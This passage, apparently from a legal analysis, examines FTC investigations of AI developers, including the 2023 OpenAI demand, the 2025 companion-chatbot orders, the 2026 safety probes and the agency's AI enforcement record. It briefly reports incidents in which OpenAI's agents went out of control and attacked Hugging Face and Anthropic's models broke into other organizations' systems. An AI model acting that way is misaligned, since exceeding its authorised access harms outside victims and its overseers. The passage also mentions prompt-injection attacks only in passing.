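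A company generally can't challenge an FTC demand in court until the government tries to enforce it, a rule the Supreme Court set in 1927. The main recent exception came from a dispute over advertising on social media.

### *Media Matters v. FTC*

Media Matters, a nonprofit media watchdog, reported in November 2023 that X, Elon Musk's social network, had shown companies' advertisements next to antisemitic posts. In May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters a sixteen-page CID as part of an investigation into whether advertisers had illegally coordinated boycotts. The agency demanded twenty categories of information, including the group's budgets, details of its editorial process and its communications with other organizations that rate websites. The CID omitted the required statement of the conduct and the law at issue.

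Media Matters sued, and in August 2025 a district judge temporarily barred the FTC from enforcing the CID, finding that it was probably retaliation for the article. The FTC asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend that ruling during its appeal, but two of the three judges on the panel refused (*Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, 2025).

The judges accepted that Media Matters didn't have to wait for the FTC to go to court to enforce the demand. Media Matters had shown that the demand was already harming its speech, because other groups had stopped working with it and its staff had held back from some reporting on the agency. The judges reasoned that if recipients always had to wait, the FTC could do this kind of damage and avoid review by never trying to enforce its demands.

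To prove retaliation, the recipient must show that the First Amendment protected what it did, that the agency's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the speech caused the response. The FTC disputed only the last point. The judges recounted Andrew Ferguson's remarks, made shortly before he became chair, about standing up to "the radical left" and investigating advertiser boycotts. They also noted that senior staff he brought in had publicly insulted Media Matters. But they described the facts as presumably unique and warned that the group still faced "a number of daunting legal hurdles".

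The appeals court never reached a final decision. The judges heard argument on 13 April 2026, and a week later the FTC, having withdrawn the CID, moved to drop its appeal (ACLU of D.C., *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, 2026). The agency said that its investigation had ended in a settlement with three advertising agencies and that it no longer needed the material (MLex, *US FTC moves to voluntarily dismiss appeal in Media Matters suit*, 2026). Media Matters accused the FTC of trying to avoid a loss, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker.

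The court dismissed the appeal on 4 May, after the two sides reached an agreement. According to Media Matters (2026), the FTC promised never to send it a substantially similar CID and confirmed in writing that the group was not the target of any investigation. The October 2025 order therefore remains a preliminary ruling on unusual facts, and later courts may not give it much weight.

The FTC also withdrew its demands to NewsGuard, which rates news sites, and to the Global Disinformation Index, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026) reported. NewsGuard's case reached the D.C. Circuit too. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reported that the judges asked NewsGuard's lawyer what harm the investigation and a related merger settlement had caused.

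The FTC may still sue an organization that has defeated its investigation in court. Techdirt, a site highly critical of Ferguson, reported that the FTC sued a transgender health nonprofit in June 2026, a month after a federal court had called the agency's investigation of the group a First Amendment violation.

### Confidentiality, and how a study can lead to a case

The FTC rarely discusses its investigations. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View*, outsiders usually don't learn that an investigation exists until the agency brings a case or closes the investigation, and the FTC only sometimes publishes a closing letter. These limits apply to the FTC, so a company that receives a civil investigative demand can generally publish it.

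The public can't use a freedom-of-information request to obtain what a company gives the FTC under a CID. But the FTC can use the material in its own cases and share it with committees of Congress and with federal and state law enforcers who promise to keep it confidential. An AI developer might reasonably worry about handing over a full description of how attackers get past a safeguard, since it would help other attackers if it leaked.

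A 6(b) order requires a company to answer the FTC's questions in a written report. A company that doesn't file the report can owe a fine for each day of delay, starting thirty days after the FTC notifies it of the failure to file. The agency may publish its conclusions, but it normally combines or anonymizes confidential business information.

Staff can act on signs of a violation even when the original request had no specific law-enforcement purpose. If a company's report suggests that it made a false claim, they can open an investigation and send a CID for the underlying records. The company would find it hard to retract its earlier answers, because one of its officials must swear to the report.

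The confidentiality terms in the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report*, which it sent to chatbot companies in 2025, also allow for enforcement. The agency promised ten days' notice before disclosing anything a company had marked confidential, except as provided in two sections of the FTC Act. One of them, Section 21(d), provides for disclosing relevant information in the FTC's own cases. The agency also told companies to identify anything they had already supplied in response to a CID or another 6(b) order, so it evidently expected CIDs and 6(b) orders to overlap.

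FTC studies have preceded lawsuits before. In June 2022 the FTC sent 6(b) orders to companies that manage prescription drug benefits, and in September 2024 it sued the three largest over insulin prices. That sequence doesn't prove that the FTC used the companies' answers as evidence, but the study probably taught its staff more about the industry.

### The three AI inquiries compared

| Inquiry | Legal power | Safety claims covered | Known result |
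|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | CID | Public statements about its products' capabilities, accuracy, limitations and risks | No public outcome |
| Seven chatbot companies, September 2025 | 6(b) orders | Statements about the limitations and risks of companion products, their intended audience and their use by minors | No public report or case |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and others, 2026 | CIDs for documents and testimony | Marketing materials and privacy policies, alongside records of incidents and safeguards (according to an unnamed source) | Still open at the end of October 2026 |

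### The 2023 demand to OpenAI

On 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a Washington nonprofit, asked the FTC to investigate the company and halt further commercial releases of the model. The Center supplemented its complaint on 10 July, and the investigation became public three days later (Logan 2023, *FTC Launches Investigation into OpenAI*). The complaint may have helped persuade the FTC to act, but the supplement probably came too late to have much influence, since staff would have needed more than a few days to write such a detailed demand.

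The public learned of the investigation because *The Washington Post* published a leaked copy of the CID. The document was 20 pages long, according to Reuters' *US FTC opens investigation into OpenAI over misleading statements* (2023). It contained 49 inquiries about the company's business and requests for 17 classes of documents, according to Mintz's *The FTC's Investigation of OpenAI* (2023).

The FTC said it was examining whether OpenAI had "engaged in unfair or deceptive privacy or data security practices" and whether it had treated consumers unfairly or deceptively in ways that could harm them, for instance by damaging their reputations. The agency was particularly concerned that ChatGPT might make up damaging statements about real people.

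Much of the demand would also have been useful for testing safety claims. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms* and the other two law firms describe requests for:

- all advertisements and public statements about the capabilities, accuracy or validity of OpenAI's products, and details of how it marketed them to businesses
- everything OpenAI had told people about its products' limitations or risks
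- research on how well consumers understood the products
- the policies and procedures OpenAI used to assess risk and safety before it released a new model
- the steps it had taken to test whether its models made false or disparaging statements about real people, and what it did about such statements
- information about "prompt injection" attacks, in which someone feeds a model instructions that override its developer's, and about a March 2023 bug that exposed some users' data

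FTC staff could have looked for false claims by comparing OpenAI's answers about its public statements with its answers about testing. If OpenAI's own surveys of consumer understanding had shown that users took a vague statement as a firm promise, the FTC would have had evidence of an implied claim without commissioning a survey.

The agency also asked about complaints that the models had caused any of the "safety challenges" OpenAI had listed in GPT-4's system card, which included false answers, disinformation, cybersecurity risks, and the spread of conventional and unconventional weapons. ArentFox Schiff thought the FTC wanted both to learn about a new technology and to get answers that might support a case, either by contradicting OpenAI's public statements or by revealing harm that Section 5 covers. Even so, the investigation was still mainly about privacy and false statements.

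The FTC's July 2023 demand to OpenAI could not have been about most of the commitments developers make today. The White House announced AI companies' voluntary commitments about a week after the demand leaked, and OpenAI didn't publish its first Preparedness Framework until December. Any deception charge would have had to rely on OpenAI's advertising, its privacy policy and what it had written about particular models.

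### Senator Cruz's objections

In September 2023 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, complained in a letter to Lina Khan, then the FTC chair. He argued that Congress had never authorized the agency to police AI and that the demand would lead it to regulate protected speech (Senate Commerce Committee, 2023).

He objected that the FTC had traditionally acted on the harm a product caused in use. He wrote that examining the design of an AI model was like regulating the design of cell phones to enforce the do-not-call registry. He especially criticized the questions about disinformation and training data, and he objected to the FTC's request for information on users who had got around ChatGPT's filters. He also wanted to know who had leaked the demand.

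The concern about speech seems fair for some of the questions. An agency that penalized a company because its chatbot repeated unpopular opinions would be close to policing speech, whatever it called the violation. But Cruz's objections are much weaker against a case about a broken safety promise. The FTC would need to show that the developer had falsely described its own conduct, but it wouldn't need to decide how a model should be designed or what it should say.

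Cruz also asked whether, before sending the CID, the FTC had evidence giving it reason to believe that OpenAI had violated Section 5. The law doesn't require that much at this stage. As Cruz wrote earlier in the same letter, the FTC needs reason to believe that a party *possesses evidence* of a violation. An agency that needed proof before requesting records could rarely investigate a company whose records are all internal.

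His more practical question was whether the commissioners had voted on the demand. Two months later, the agency adopted its general resolution on AI. The FTC issued the longer demands of 2026 under a Republican chair.

The FTC doesn't appear to have announced a complaint, settlement or closing letter from its 2023 investigation of OpenAI. Staff might have found nothing wrong, found a case too weak to pursue, or let the matter lapse when the agency's leadership changed. The lack of an announcement therefore doesn't show that the FTC approved of OpenAI's conduct or that a case is coming.

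### The companion-chatbot orders of 2025

On 11 September 2025 the FTC announced 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Anthropic was not on the list. The orders were for a study of how the companies measure, test and monitor the effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers. All three commissioners then in office voted for the study. The FTC's announcement referred to chatbots that communicate "like a friend or confidant", which some young users might come to trust.

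The orders covered much more than chatbots marketed as friends. The FTC defined an AI companion as a generative AI program that can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, professional advice or entertainment. ChatGPT fits that definition. The orders defined "negative impact" even more broadly, as any actual or potential adverse effect related to a product's outputs, use or design.

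Each company had 45 days to answer 23 numbered requests, some of them several pages long. Most covered the period from January 2022 onward.

The FTC asked how a company had tested and red-teamed each product before releasing it. For every assessment of negative impacts, the company had to give the product version, its deployment date, the measures and thresholds used, and the job title of the person who approved the deployment. It also had to list the safeguards it had considered and explain why it had rejected any of them. The FTC also asked how the company looked for problems after deployment and what it did about them.

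These are very close to the records FTC staff would need to check whether Larkfield "completes dangerous-capability tests before every frontier release". They would show whether a company tested the version it released. A list of rejected safeguards could be even more revealing, because a company that advertised strong protections would have to admit under oath that it had rejected a stronger one and explain why. The company may have had a good reason, for example that a filter blocked too many harmless conversations.

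The companies had to produce each materially different claim they had made to users or app stores about a product's accuracy, limitations, risks and suitable audience. They also had to say where and when each claim appeared and which users it was aimed at. That would help the FTC show that a safety claim reached customers and didn't only appear in a policy document, which is a difficulty discussed earlier.

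The questions about minors were the most specific. The FTC asked how companies decided whether to allow sexually themed conversations with people under 18, how they estimated users' ages, and what their systems did when a user seemed to be a child. It also asked for monthly counts of complaints by age group and every document about concerns that employees or contractors had raised over negative impacts. If an engineer had warned that an age filter didn't work while the company was advertising the filter to parents, the company's answer should include both the warning and the advertisement.

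The study would probably provide little evidence about catastrophic risk. Its definition of negative impact is broad enough to include a chatbot that helps someone make a weapon, but the study was about children and teenagers, and a company could answer it fully without saying much about bioweapons tests. The FTC also did not ask directly about safety frameworks.

The FTC doesn't seem to have published a report from the study or announced a case based on it. A wait of more than a year is not unusual. The agency's 2024 study of AI investments produced a staff report within a year, but its study of social media and video streaming companies ran from December 2020 to September 2024. Even without a report, companies' sworn answers may already have helped staff decide what to ask for in 2026.

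### What the FTC has confirmed about the 2026 investigation

On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. A senior official, unnamed in Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), described the inquiry as industry-wide. The official said the agency planned to demand information and executives' testimony from AI organizations including METR, the nonprofit evaluator that had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

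The investigation seems to have begun before that attack. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that it was already under way when OpenAI's model went out of control. The official cited by Reuters said that Ferguson had been concerned about the companies earlier, but that the attack made the matter more urgent. The FTC hasn't said what originally prompted the investigation, so it may be looking at conduct unrelated to the July incidents.

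The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. A spokesperson confirmed both to CBS News and said they were meant to gather information about potential consumer protection violations, but the agency declined to comment further (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

Most of what the public knows about the demands' contents comes from one unnamed person. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported, based on that person's account, that each demand was more than 50 pages long. The FTC wanted marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The same person said the agency planned to make top executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organizations later.

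On 26 October an FTC spokesperson confirmed one of those plans to Axios, saying the agency had sent demands that day for Anthropic executives to testify. The spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had also received demands for testimony, but didn't name anyone. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, added that OpenAI was the only other AI company the FTC had subpoenaed for documents that month, and that more organizations would receive demands later. METR had apparently not received a demand by then.

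### What the 2026 demands suggest about a deception case

The request for marketing materials is the best sign so far that FTC staff are considering a deception case, where advertisements are essential because they show what the company claimed. Advertisements would add little to an unfairness case over a model that hacked other organizations.

It isn't a very strong sign, though. The FTC asked OpenAI for advertisements in 2023 too, and no known case followed. Staff may include such a request in most consumer protection demands. A request for documents on privacy policies could also mean the agency is more interested in the user images that OpenAI's agents posted online than in any promises the companies made about dangerous capabilities.

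The demands should settle part of this question, since each must state the conduct under investigation and the law it may violate. Unlike the 2023 CID, they do not seem to have leaked.

Testimony could help the FTC clarify what documents often leave unclear. Staff can ask an executive what a phrase on the company's website was supposed to mean and who approved it, or when the executive learned that tests were late. The answers would be especially useful for promises that depend on a company's beliefs, such as Anthropic's promise to delay development if it has a significant lead. If a witness says "I don't recall," a colleague's messages might provide the answer.

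### How the companies responded

OpenAI told Axios that safety "remains a top priority" and that it would "engage constructively with the FTC". *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no statement from Anthropic in coverage of the October CIDs.

Anthropic addressed the investigation in its IPO filing, on the same day the FTC demanded its executives' testimony. It told investors that the inquiry could result in significant costs and changes to the design of its models. It also warned that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Companies have good reason to list every serious risk in such a filing, so these warnings don't show that Anthropic expects to lose a case.

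Curi thought the demands for testimony seemed to confirm Anthropic's warning about scrutiny. But the FTC had said that people at other companies received such demands too, and the agency may have named Anthropic only because reporters had asked about it.

To use *Media Matters* to fight the demands, Anthropic would have to show that its public speech about AI policy, which the First Amendment protects, caused the investigation. The FTC has an obvious alternative explanation, since Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organizations' systems. Ferguson's reported comments are also about conduct. He has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone, and Curi reports that he has said unsafe AI systems shouldn't be released. Anthropic would need evidence much closer to the insults and political threats in the *Media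 Matters* record.

### Demands to outside evaluators

A demand to METR would raise different problems. Evaluators can have evidence that a developer doesn't, such as notes on which version they tested, how much time they had and what they asked for but didn't receive. If a developer advertised that outside experts had examined its model thoroughly, those notes might be the quickest way to check the claim.

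METR could also have to answer for its own statements, since the official Reuters cited listed it among the organizations under investigation. A nonprofit can be outside the FTC Act, as explained earlier, which would make charges against METR difficult. The FTC could still demand METR's records, because it can send a CID to anyone with relevant information.

Developers give evaluators access voluntarily, and they may share less if they expect the FTC to obtain every candid email. Evaluators may also become more careful about what they write down. The FTC could limit these effects by requesting specific test records and correspondence, and by getting as much as possible from the developer first. In Larkfield's case, the contractor's start and finish dates would be enough to show that the August tests were late.

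## What the FTC has charged, and dropped, in AI cases

The FTC does not appear to have charged a leading AI developer with breaking a safety commitment. Most of its AI cases have been against smaller companies that exaggerated what their products could do, although a few of those products were meant to keep people safe. The agency has continued to bring such cases under Andrew Ferguson, who became chair in January 2025. It has also canceled one AI order and proposed a theory of deception that could reach much further than any case it has brought.

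### Operation AI Comply

In September 2024, when Lina Khan was chair, the FTC announced five cases as Operation AI Comply. The one most relevant to claims about testing was against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The company told customers they could sue for assault without a lawyer, and offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address. According to the FTC's complaint, DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's, and it had no lawyers of its own.

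DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. The order also bars the company from claiming that its service can replace any kind of professional unless it has evidence.

Three of the other cases were about online stores that would supposedly earn money with little effort from their owners:

- Ascend Ecom promised that its "cutting edge" AI tools would help customers earn thousands of dollars a month. The FTC alleged that nearly all of them never saw the promised income, and that the scheme took at least $25 million.
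- Ecommerce Empire Builders charged as much as $35,000 for an "AI-powered" store and advertised income of $10,000 a month. The FTC alleged that it had no evidence for that figure.
- FBA Machine called its AI-assisted stores "risk-free" and guaranteed refunds. The FTC put its customers' losses at more than $15.9 million.

By the time of the announcement, federal courts had temporarily halted all three businesses and put them under receivers. These were old-fashioned schemes with AI added to the sales pitch, so they offer little evidence of how the FTC would treat a safety framework. But the FTC also alleged broken promises about the sellers' own conduct, including that Ascend frequently failed to honor its "guaranteed buyback".

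All five commissioners voted for those four cases. They split 3–2 on the fifth, against a writing tool called Rytr, with Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak voting no. The FTC later reversed itself on Rytr.

### The cases closest to safety claims

Four other cases involved claims about safety, bias or accuracy that resemble what AI developers publish about their models.

| Company | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Main relief |
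|---|---|---|---|
| NGL Labs, July 2024 | AI moderation filtered out cyberbullying on its anonymous messaging app | The claim was false, and NGL had marketed the app to children | $5 million and a ban on offering anonymous messaging apps to under-18s |
| Evolv, November 2024 | AI scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items | Scanners missed weapons in schools, including a seven-inch knife, and flagged items like laptops | No unsupported claims. Certain schools could cancel their contracts |
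| IntelliVision, December 2024 | Facial recognition had "zero gender or racial bias" and had trained on millions of faces | The company lacked evidence for the bias claim, and its training images showed about 100,000 people | No misrepresentations about accuracy or bias, and proper testing before making such claims |
| Workado, April 2025 | A tool could identify AI-written text with 98% accuracy | Independent testing put its accuracy on general text at 53% | No unsupported accuracy claims, and a notice to customers |

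Evolv's case is probably the most useful comparison for a developer that sells to hospitals or banks. Its customers were institutions buying protection for other people, and they could not easily check the scanners before relying on them. The option to cancel would also suit Larkfield's hospital, which signed a three-year contract after a salesperson gave it a false answer about testing.

NGL's claim was about a safeguard it ran itself. An AI developer makes a similar claim when it tells customers that its filters block questions about weapons. The FTC doesn't need a new legal theory to charge a company whose advertised filter doesn't work.

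None of the four cases depended entirely on a promise about the developer's own conduct. IntelliVision came closest because its claim about the number of faces in its training data described how it built its product. According to the FTC, Workado also misdescribed how it developed its model by claiming that it used a wide range of writing, when the model was suited only to academic text. Customers couldn't check either claim by looking at the product.

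In both cases, though, the FTC could also argue that the product worked less well than advertised. It could not argue that against Larkfield if the late tests showed that the August model was safe. The privacy cases discussed earlier, in which companies broke promises about users' data, are better precedents for a charge based only on conduct.

Ferguson supported the IntelliVision case in a separate statement, though he did not accept that different error rates for different groups necessarily amount to bias. He reasoned that a company that uses an ambiguous word without defining it must be able to support every reasonable reading. That reasoning would apply equally to words like "safe" and "contained".

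The FTC kept bringing cases about AI products after Ferguson became chair. In April 2025 it announced Workado's settlement, and in August it sued Air AI, which sold businesses a conversational tool that would supposedly replace human customer service staff. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, describes the agency's earlier AI work as largely about deceptive capability claims.

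The FTC has also used its unfairness authority against a company that failed to test an AI system. In December 2023 it charged the pharmacy chain Rite Aid with using facial recognition to look for shoplifters without reasonable safeguards. The complaint alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, and that staff wrongly accused people, including children. According to an FTC summary of its AI work from June 2021 to January 2025, most of the people wrongly accused were people of color (FTC). The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. The missing tests were an important part of the case, but the FTC also had evidence of thousands of false matches.

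In January 2025 the FTC referred a complaint against Snap, which owns Snapchat, to the Justice Department over alleged risks that its My AI chatbot posed to young users. Ferguson dissented, writing that the complaint misread Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment. The complaint never became public. In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, Moriarty (2026) argues that if it resembled later state complaints, which accused Snap of falsely calling the chatbot safe, it would have been a straightforward deception case. But Ferguson may have been objecting to a different part of the complaint.

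### Why the FTC canceled the Rytr order

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could produce customer reviews. A subscriber typed a few words and got a detailed review, often with facts the subscriber had never supplied. According to the FTC's 2024 complaint, some subscribers generated tens of thousands of reviews.

The FTC charged Rytr with providing the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, the legal term for giving other people the tools to deceive. It also charged Rytr with unfairness, alleging that the service would flood the market with fake reviews. Rytr settled, and the final order of December 2024 banned it from selling any service for generating reviews.

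On 22 December 2025, Ferguson and Mark Meador, by then the only commissioners, voted to set that order aside, with Rytr's agreement. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, they concluded that the complaint did not describe a violation of Section 5.

The commissioners recognized three situations in which a company can be liable for supplying the tools of deception: when it gives sellers deceptive marketing material, when it sells something inherently deceptive, and when it knows or has reason to know that a buyer will use its product to break the law. They found none of these in Rytr's case. A customer could honestly use the tool to write a first draft of a review, and the complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false one. They repeated Ferguson's earlier objection that, under the same theory, the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones would be equally liable.

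They rejected the unfairness charge because the complaint alleged no facts showing that the tool was likely to injure consumers. They also thought the FTC had dismissed the tool's benefits without evidence.

Most of this reasoning would not protect a developer that broke a safety commitment, because that case would be about the developer's own false statement, whereas the case against Rytr was about what its customers might write. The commissioners wrote that companies should still answer for deceiving consumers "about the capabilities of their generative AI", and cited DoNotPay as an example. The FTC was giving examples of conduct it would still pursue, and the wording doesn't suggest that it meant to exclude other kinds of deception, though a developer could point out that a promise to finish tests before release isn't strictly about a model's capabilities.

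The decision is a bigger obstacle to an unfairness case. Suppose the FTC charged Larkfield with unfairness for releasing a model without first testing whether it could help someone build a weapon. If nobody had misused the model, the complaint would have much the same weakness as the one against Rytr. The attack on Hugging Face differs because OpenAI's own agents carried it out and it had an identifiable victim.

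The commissioners also relied on the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed the FTC to review its existing orders and, where appropriate, modify or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". They reasoned that Rytr had not broken the law, so the order did nothing for consumers and any burden on innovation was undue. They did not estimate what the order had cost Rytr. By that reasoning, an order based on a well-supported deception charge should stand.

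A developer could still argue for a stricter version of the test. It might say that even if it had deceived its customers, an order delaying new models would burden innovation more than the violation justified. The Rytr decision doesn't settle whether the FTC would accept that argument, but the developer would probably raise it in any settlement talks.

The plan also directed the FTC to check whether investigations begun under the previous administration relied on theories of liability that unduly burdened AI innovation. That instruction would have covered the 2023 investigation of OpenAI, if it was still open. The instruction might help explain why no public case followed, though the FTC hasn't said so.

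The FTC Act also lets commissioners reopen an order if facts or law have changed or if they believe the public interest requires it. The Rytr order lasted about a year before the FTC reversed it, and a later Commission could end an order against an AI developer in the same way.

When the FTC announced the reversal, Christopher Mufarrige, director of its Bureau of Consumer Protection, said the agency was "targeting fraud and tangible consumer harm". Finishing a test late can make a developer's promise false even if the test finds nothing dangerous, but the agency may not give such a case high priority.

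### The proposed policy statement of July 2026

The proposed policy statement began as part of the Trump administration's effort to limit state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a bill's ten-year moratorium on enforcing such laws. That December, Trump ordered the FTC, in Executive Order 14365, to explain when Section 5 overrides state laws that require changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs".

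The main target was a Colorado law meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating. The administration thought the law would push companies to distort their models' answers. The FTC's deadline passed in March 2026. Moriarty writes that some observers assumed the agency had dropped the project, since Colorado had replaced the law. But on 1 July the FTC published its proposal, after a 2–0 vote, and asked for evidence about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

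The FTC argues that by selling their systems as tools for solving problems, AI companies have represented that the systems "aim to produce the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". It also cites one developer's finding that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. From this it concludes that users reasonably expect accuracy unless the company tells them otherwise.

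A company may therefore deceive its users if it deliberately steers a model toward some other goal without telling them. The law firm Steptoe quotes the FTC's example of a developer that secretly trains its model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices". The company's reason for steering the model doesn't matter, so complying with a state law would be no excuse. But the FTC does not treat hallucinations, which are false answers caused by a model's technical limits, as deception in themselves.

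A company can avoid the problem by telling users, in a prominent and persistent notice, that its system puts certain objectives ahead of what they ask for or expect. A line in the terms of service would not be enough. Steptoe notes that the FTC gives little guidance on what kind of notice would suffice.

The FTC also claims that Section 5 overrides state law to the extent that the two conflict. Moriarty finds this claim half-hearted because the agency never identifies a state law that conflicts with Section 5. The disclosure remedy makes a conflict hard to find, since a company could follow the state law and tell its users that it had done so.

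The Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal at the end of August, a month after the comment period closed. The FTC doesn't seem to have adopted a final version since. Even a final version would only describe how the agency reads the law, so the FTC would still have to prove in court that a particular company had deceived its customers.

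### Objections to the proposal

Bilal Sayyed directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, filed in a personal capacity, Sayyed (2026) agrees that Section 5 covers AI and that a company needs evidence for a specific claim about what its system can do. Sayyed objects to how the FTC decides that a company has made an implied promise.

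The FTC quoted slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" from several companies and treated them as a single promise by the whole industry. Sayyed regards much of this language as puffery and argues that, under the 1983 statement, the FTC would need surveys or customer testimony for each company to show that people read a promise into its slogans.

The 90% figure may show that people rely on AI answers, but it doesn't fill this gap, because people could rely on them while expecting the developer to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone. The FTC acknowledges that AI systems often pursue several objectives and that users often expect this. Sayyed replies that the FTC must then explain which undisclosed objectives are deceptive, and notes that the agency admits the line "may be difficult to draw".

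Sayyed also thinks "accuracy" is too vague for many of the ways people use AI. A model can get a date wrong, but a question about whether to leave a marriage has no single correct answer. The law firm ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) similarly argues that the FTC has misunderstood how companies build AI systems.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF's *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026) explains why there is no neutral, unaltered version of a useful chatbot that a developer could be accused of distorting. A language model first learns patterns in a huge amount of text. At that stage it is often bad at answering questions, so the developer trains it further, partly on people's judgments about which answers are better. Every useful chatbot reflects choices of this kind.

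The three groups mainly object that the First Amendment protects those choices. They compare the proposal to an agency telling newspapers that they have implicitly promised to report the truth, and must therefore change their editing or print a government-approved disclaimer. They also object that the FTC's examples mostly concern one side of a political argument, such as the pursuit of "equity", and warn that a later Commission could use the same theory against a model's answers about vaccines or climate science. Finally, they argue that the proposal exceeds the FTC's authority under Section 5 and that its vagueness would make it easier for officials to improperly pressure developers.

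Moriarty reads the proposal more narrowly, as having the FTC judge companies' claims about their models rather than the models' output. A company could then make its chatbot as left-wing as it liked if it didn't claim otherwise. But to show that a company falsely called its chatbot unbiased, the FTC would still have to decide which answers are biased.

The FTC has avoided this kind of judgment before. In 2004 it declined to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive. Timothy Muris, then the chair, explained that the agency couldn't evaluate the complaint without evaluating the news itself. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) contrasts this with the FTC's 1967 case against Rodale Press, a publisher whose advertisements promised that a health encyclopedia would help readers prevent most diseases. The FTC ruled on the advertisements and did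 not challenge the book's contents.

The critics seem right that the FTC needs better evidence for such a broad implied promise. But most of their objections would not apply to a case about an express safety commitment. Public Knowledge and the other groups accept that the agency has authority over AI companies' marketing and security claims. To check whether Larkfield finished its tests before 4 August, the FTC would need the company's test logs but would not have to judge the chatbot's answers. A claim like "our chatbot is safe for children" falls between an express commitment of that kind and a broad implied promise, because the FTC would have to look at what the chatbot said.

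### What the proposal could mean for safety commitments

If the FTC's theory survived, the agency could treat a developer as having made promises it never wrote. Moriarty suggests that users might also expect a company to keep their data reasonably secure, to recommend products in their interest rather than an advertiser's, or to train its models only on data it obtained lawfully. A company that did otherwise without clearly disclosing it could face a deception charge.

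The same reasoning might apply to safety tests. Most customers probably assume that a company selling a powerful model has checked it for serious dangers. If a developer's general marketing implied this but the developer had skipped the tests, the FTC could charge it even if it had never published a safety framework. Developers would then have less to gain from making no safety promises.

*International Harvester* makes this doubtful, because the commissioners in that case refused to treat silence about a rare danger as deception. Moriarty thinks the 2026 proposal relies on a similarly broad theory. The FTC could answer that AI companies have encouraged people to trust their products, but it would have to connect that encouragement to what people believe about testing. *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, by the law firm BCLP, points out that the proposal leaves a gap between ordinary cases about software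 capabilities and cases about ideological steering. A case about a missed safety test would fall into that gap.

The proposal could also make some safety measures legally risky. A model that refuses a dangerous request or deliberately gives an incomplete answer isn't giving the user the best answer it can. Sayyed argues that an undisclosed safety refusal steers users away from their objective "in the same formal sense" as an undisclosed political goal.

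The FTC tries to avoid this result in a footnote that exempts refusals to produce content the First Amendment doesn't protect, as well as limits imposed for cybersecurity. Sayyed thinks these exceptions may be sensible policy but says the FTC hasn't explained why they follow from deception law. If they don't, a later Commission could narrow them without changing the basic theory.

The exemption may also be too narrow for the dangers that developers worry about most. Larkfield, for example, might train its model to give vague answers when anyone asks how to grow a dangerous virus, and not tell users. Much of the relevant information is in textbooks and scientific papers, which the First Amendment generally protects, so a biology student who got a vague answer could complain that Larkfield had steered the model away from accuracy without saying so. An open refusal would be less risky, since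 the student would know that the model was withholding something.

Safeguards against discrimination are at greater legal risk because the FTC uses them as examples of possible deception. A developer that adjusts a hiring tool to avoid unequal results might have to tell every user about the adjustment. Sayyed suggests that the FTC state plainly that safety training and refusals don't violate Section 5 if they are consistent with the company's disclosed policies.

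Such disclosures would give the FTC more statements to test. If Larkfield announced that its model withholds instructions for growing dangerous viruses, it would need a reasonable basis for that claim. The FTC has already suggested that boilerplate won't be enough, though a developer might decide a general notice is safer than a precise one.

The FTC has also recently tried to apply deception law to other decisions about content. In February 2026 it warned Apple News that the app's selection of stories could deceive users, an argument the Cato Institute considers very similar to the one about AI. If courts reject that kind of argument, the FTC could still bring an ordinary case against a developer over a false claim about testing, but the developer might try to present the case as part of the same campaign.

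### Who decides whether to charge a developer

The FTC Act provides for five commissioners, no more than three of them from one party. Trump removed the Democrats Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya in March 2025, and Holyoak left later that year. Two Republicans, Ferguson and Meador, have made the recent decisions on AI, casting the only votes on the Rytr reversal and the July 2026 proposal. With only two commissioners voting, either one could block a complaint.

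Moriarty regrets that there is no longer a commissioner from the other party to criticize the agency's decisions or vouch for them. A company that has quarreled with the administration would find it harder to argue that a case against it was political if commissioners from both parties had voted for the charges.

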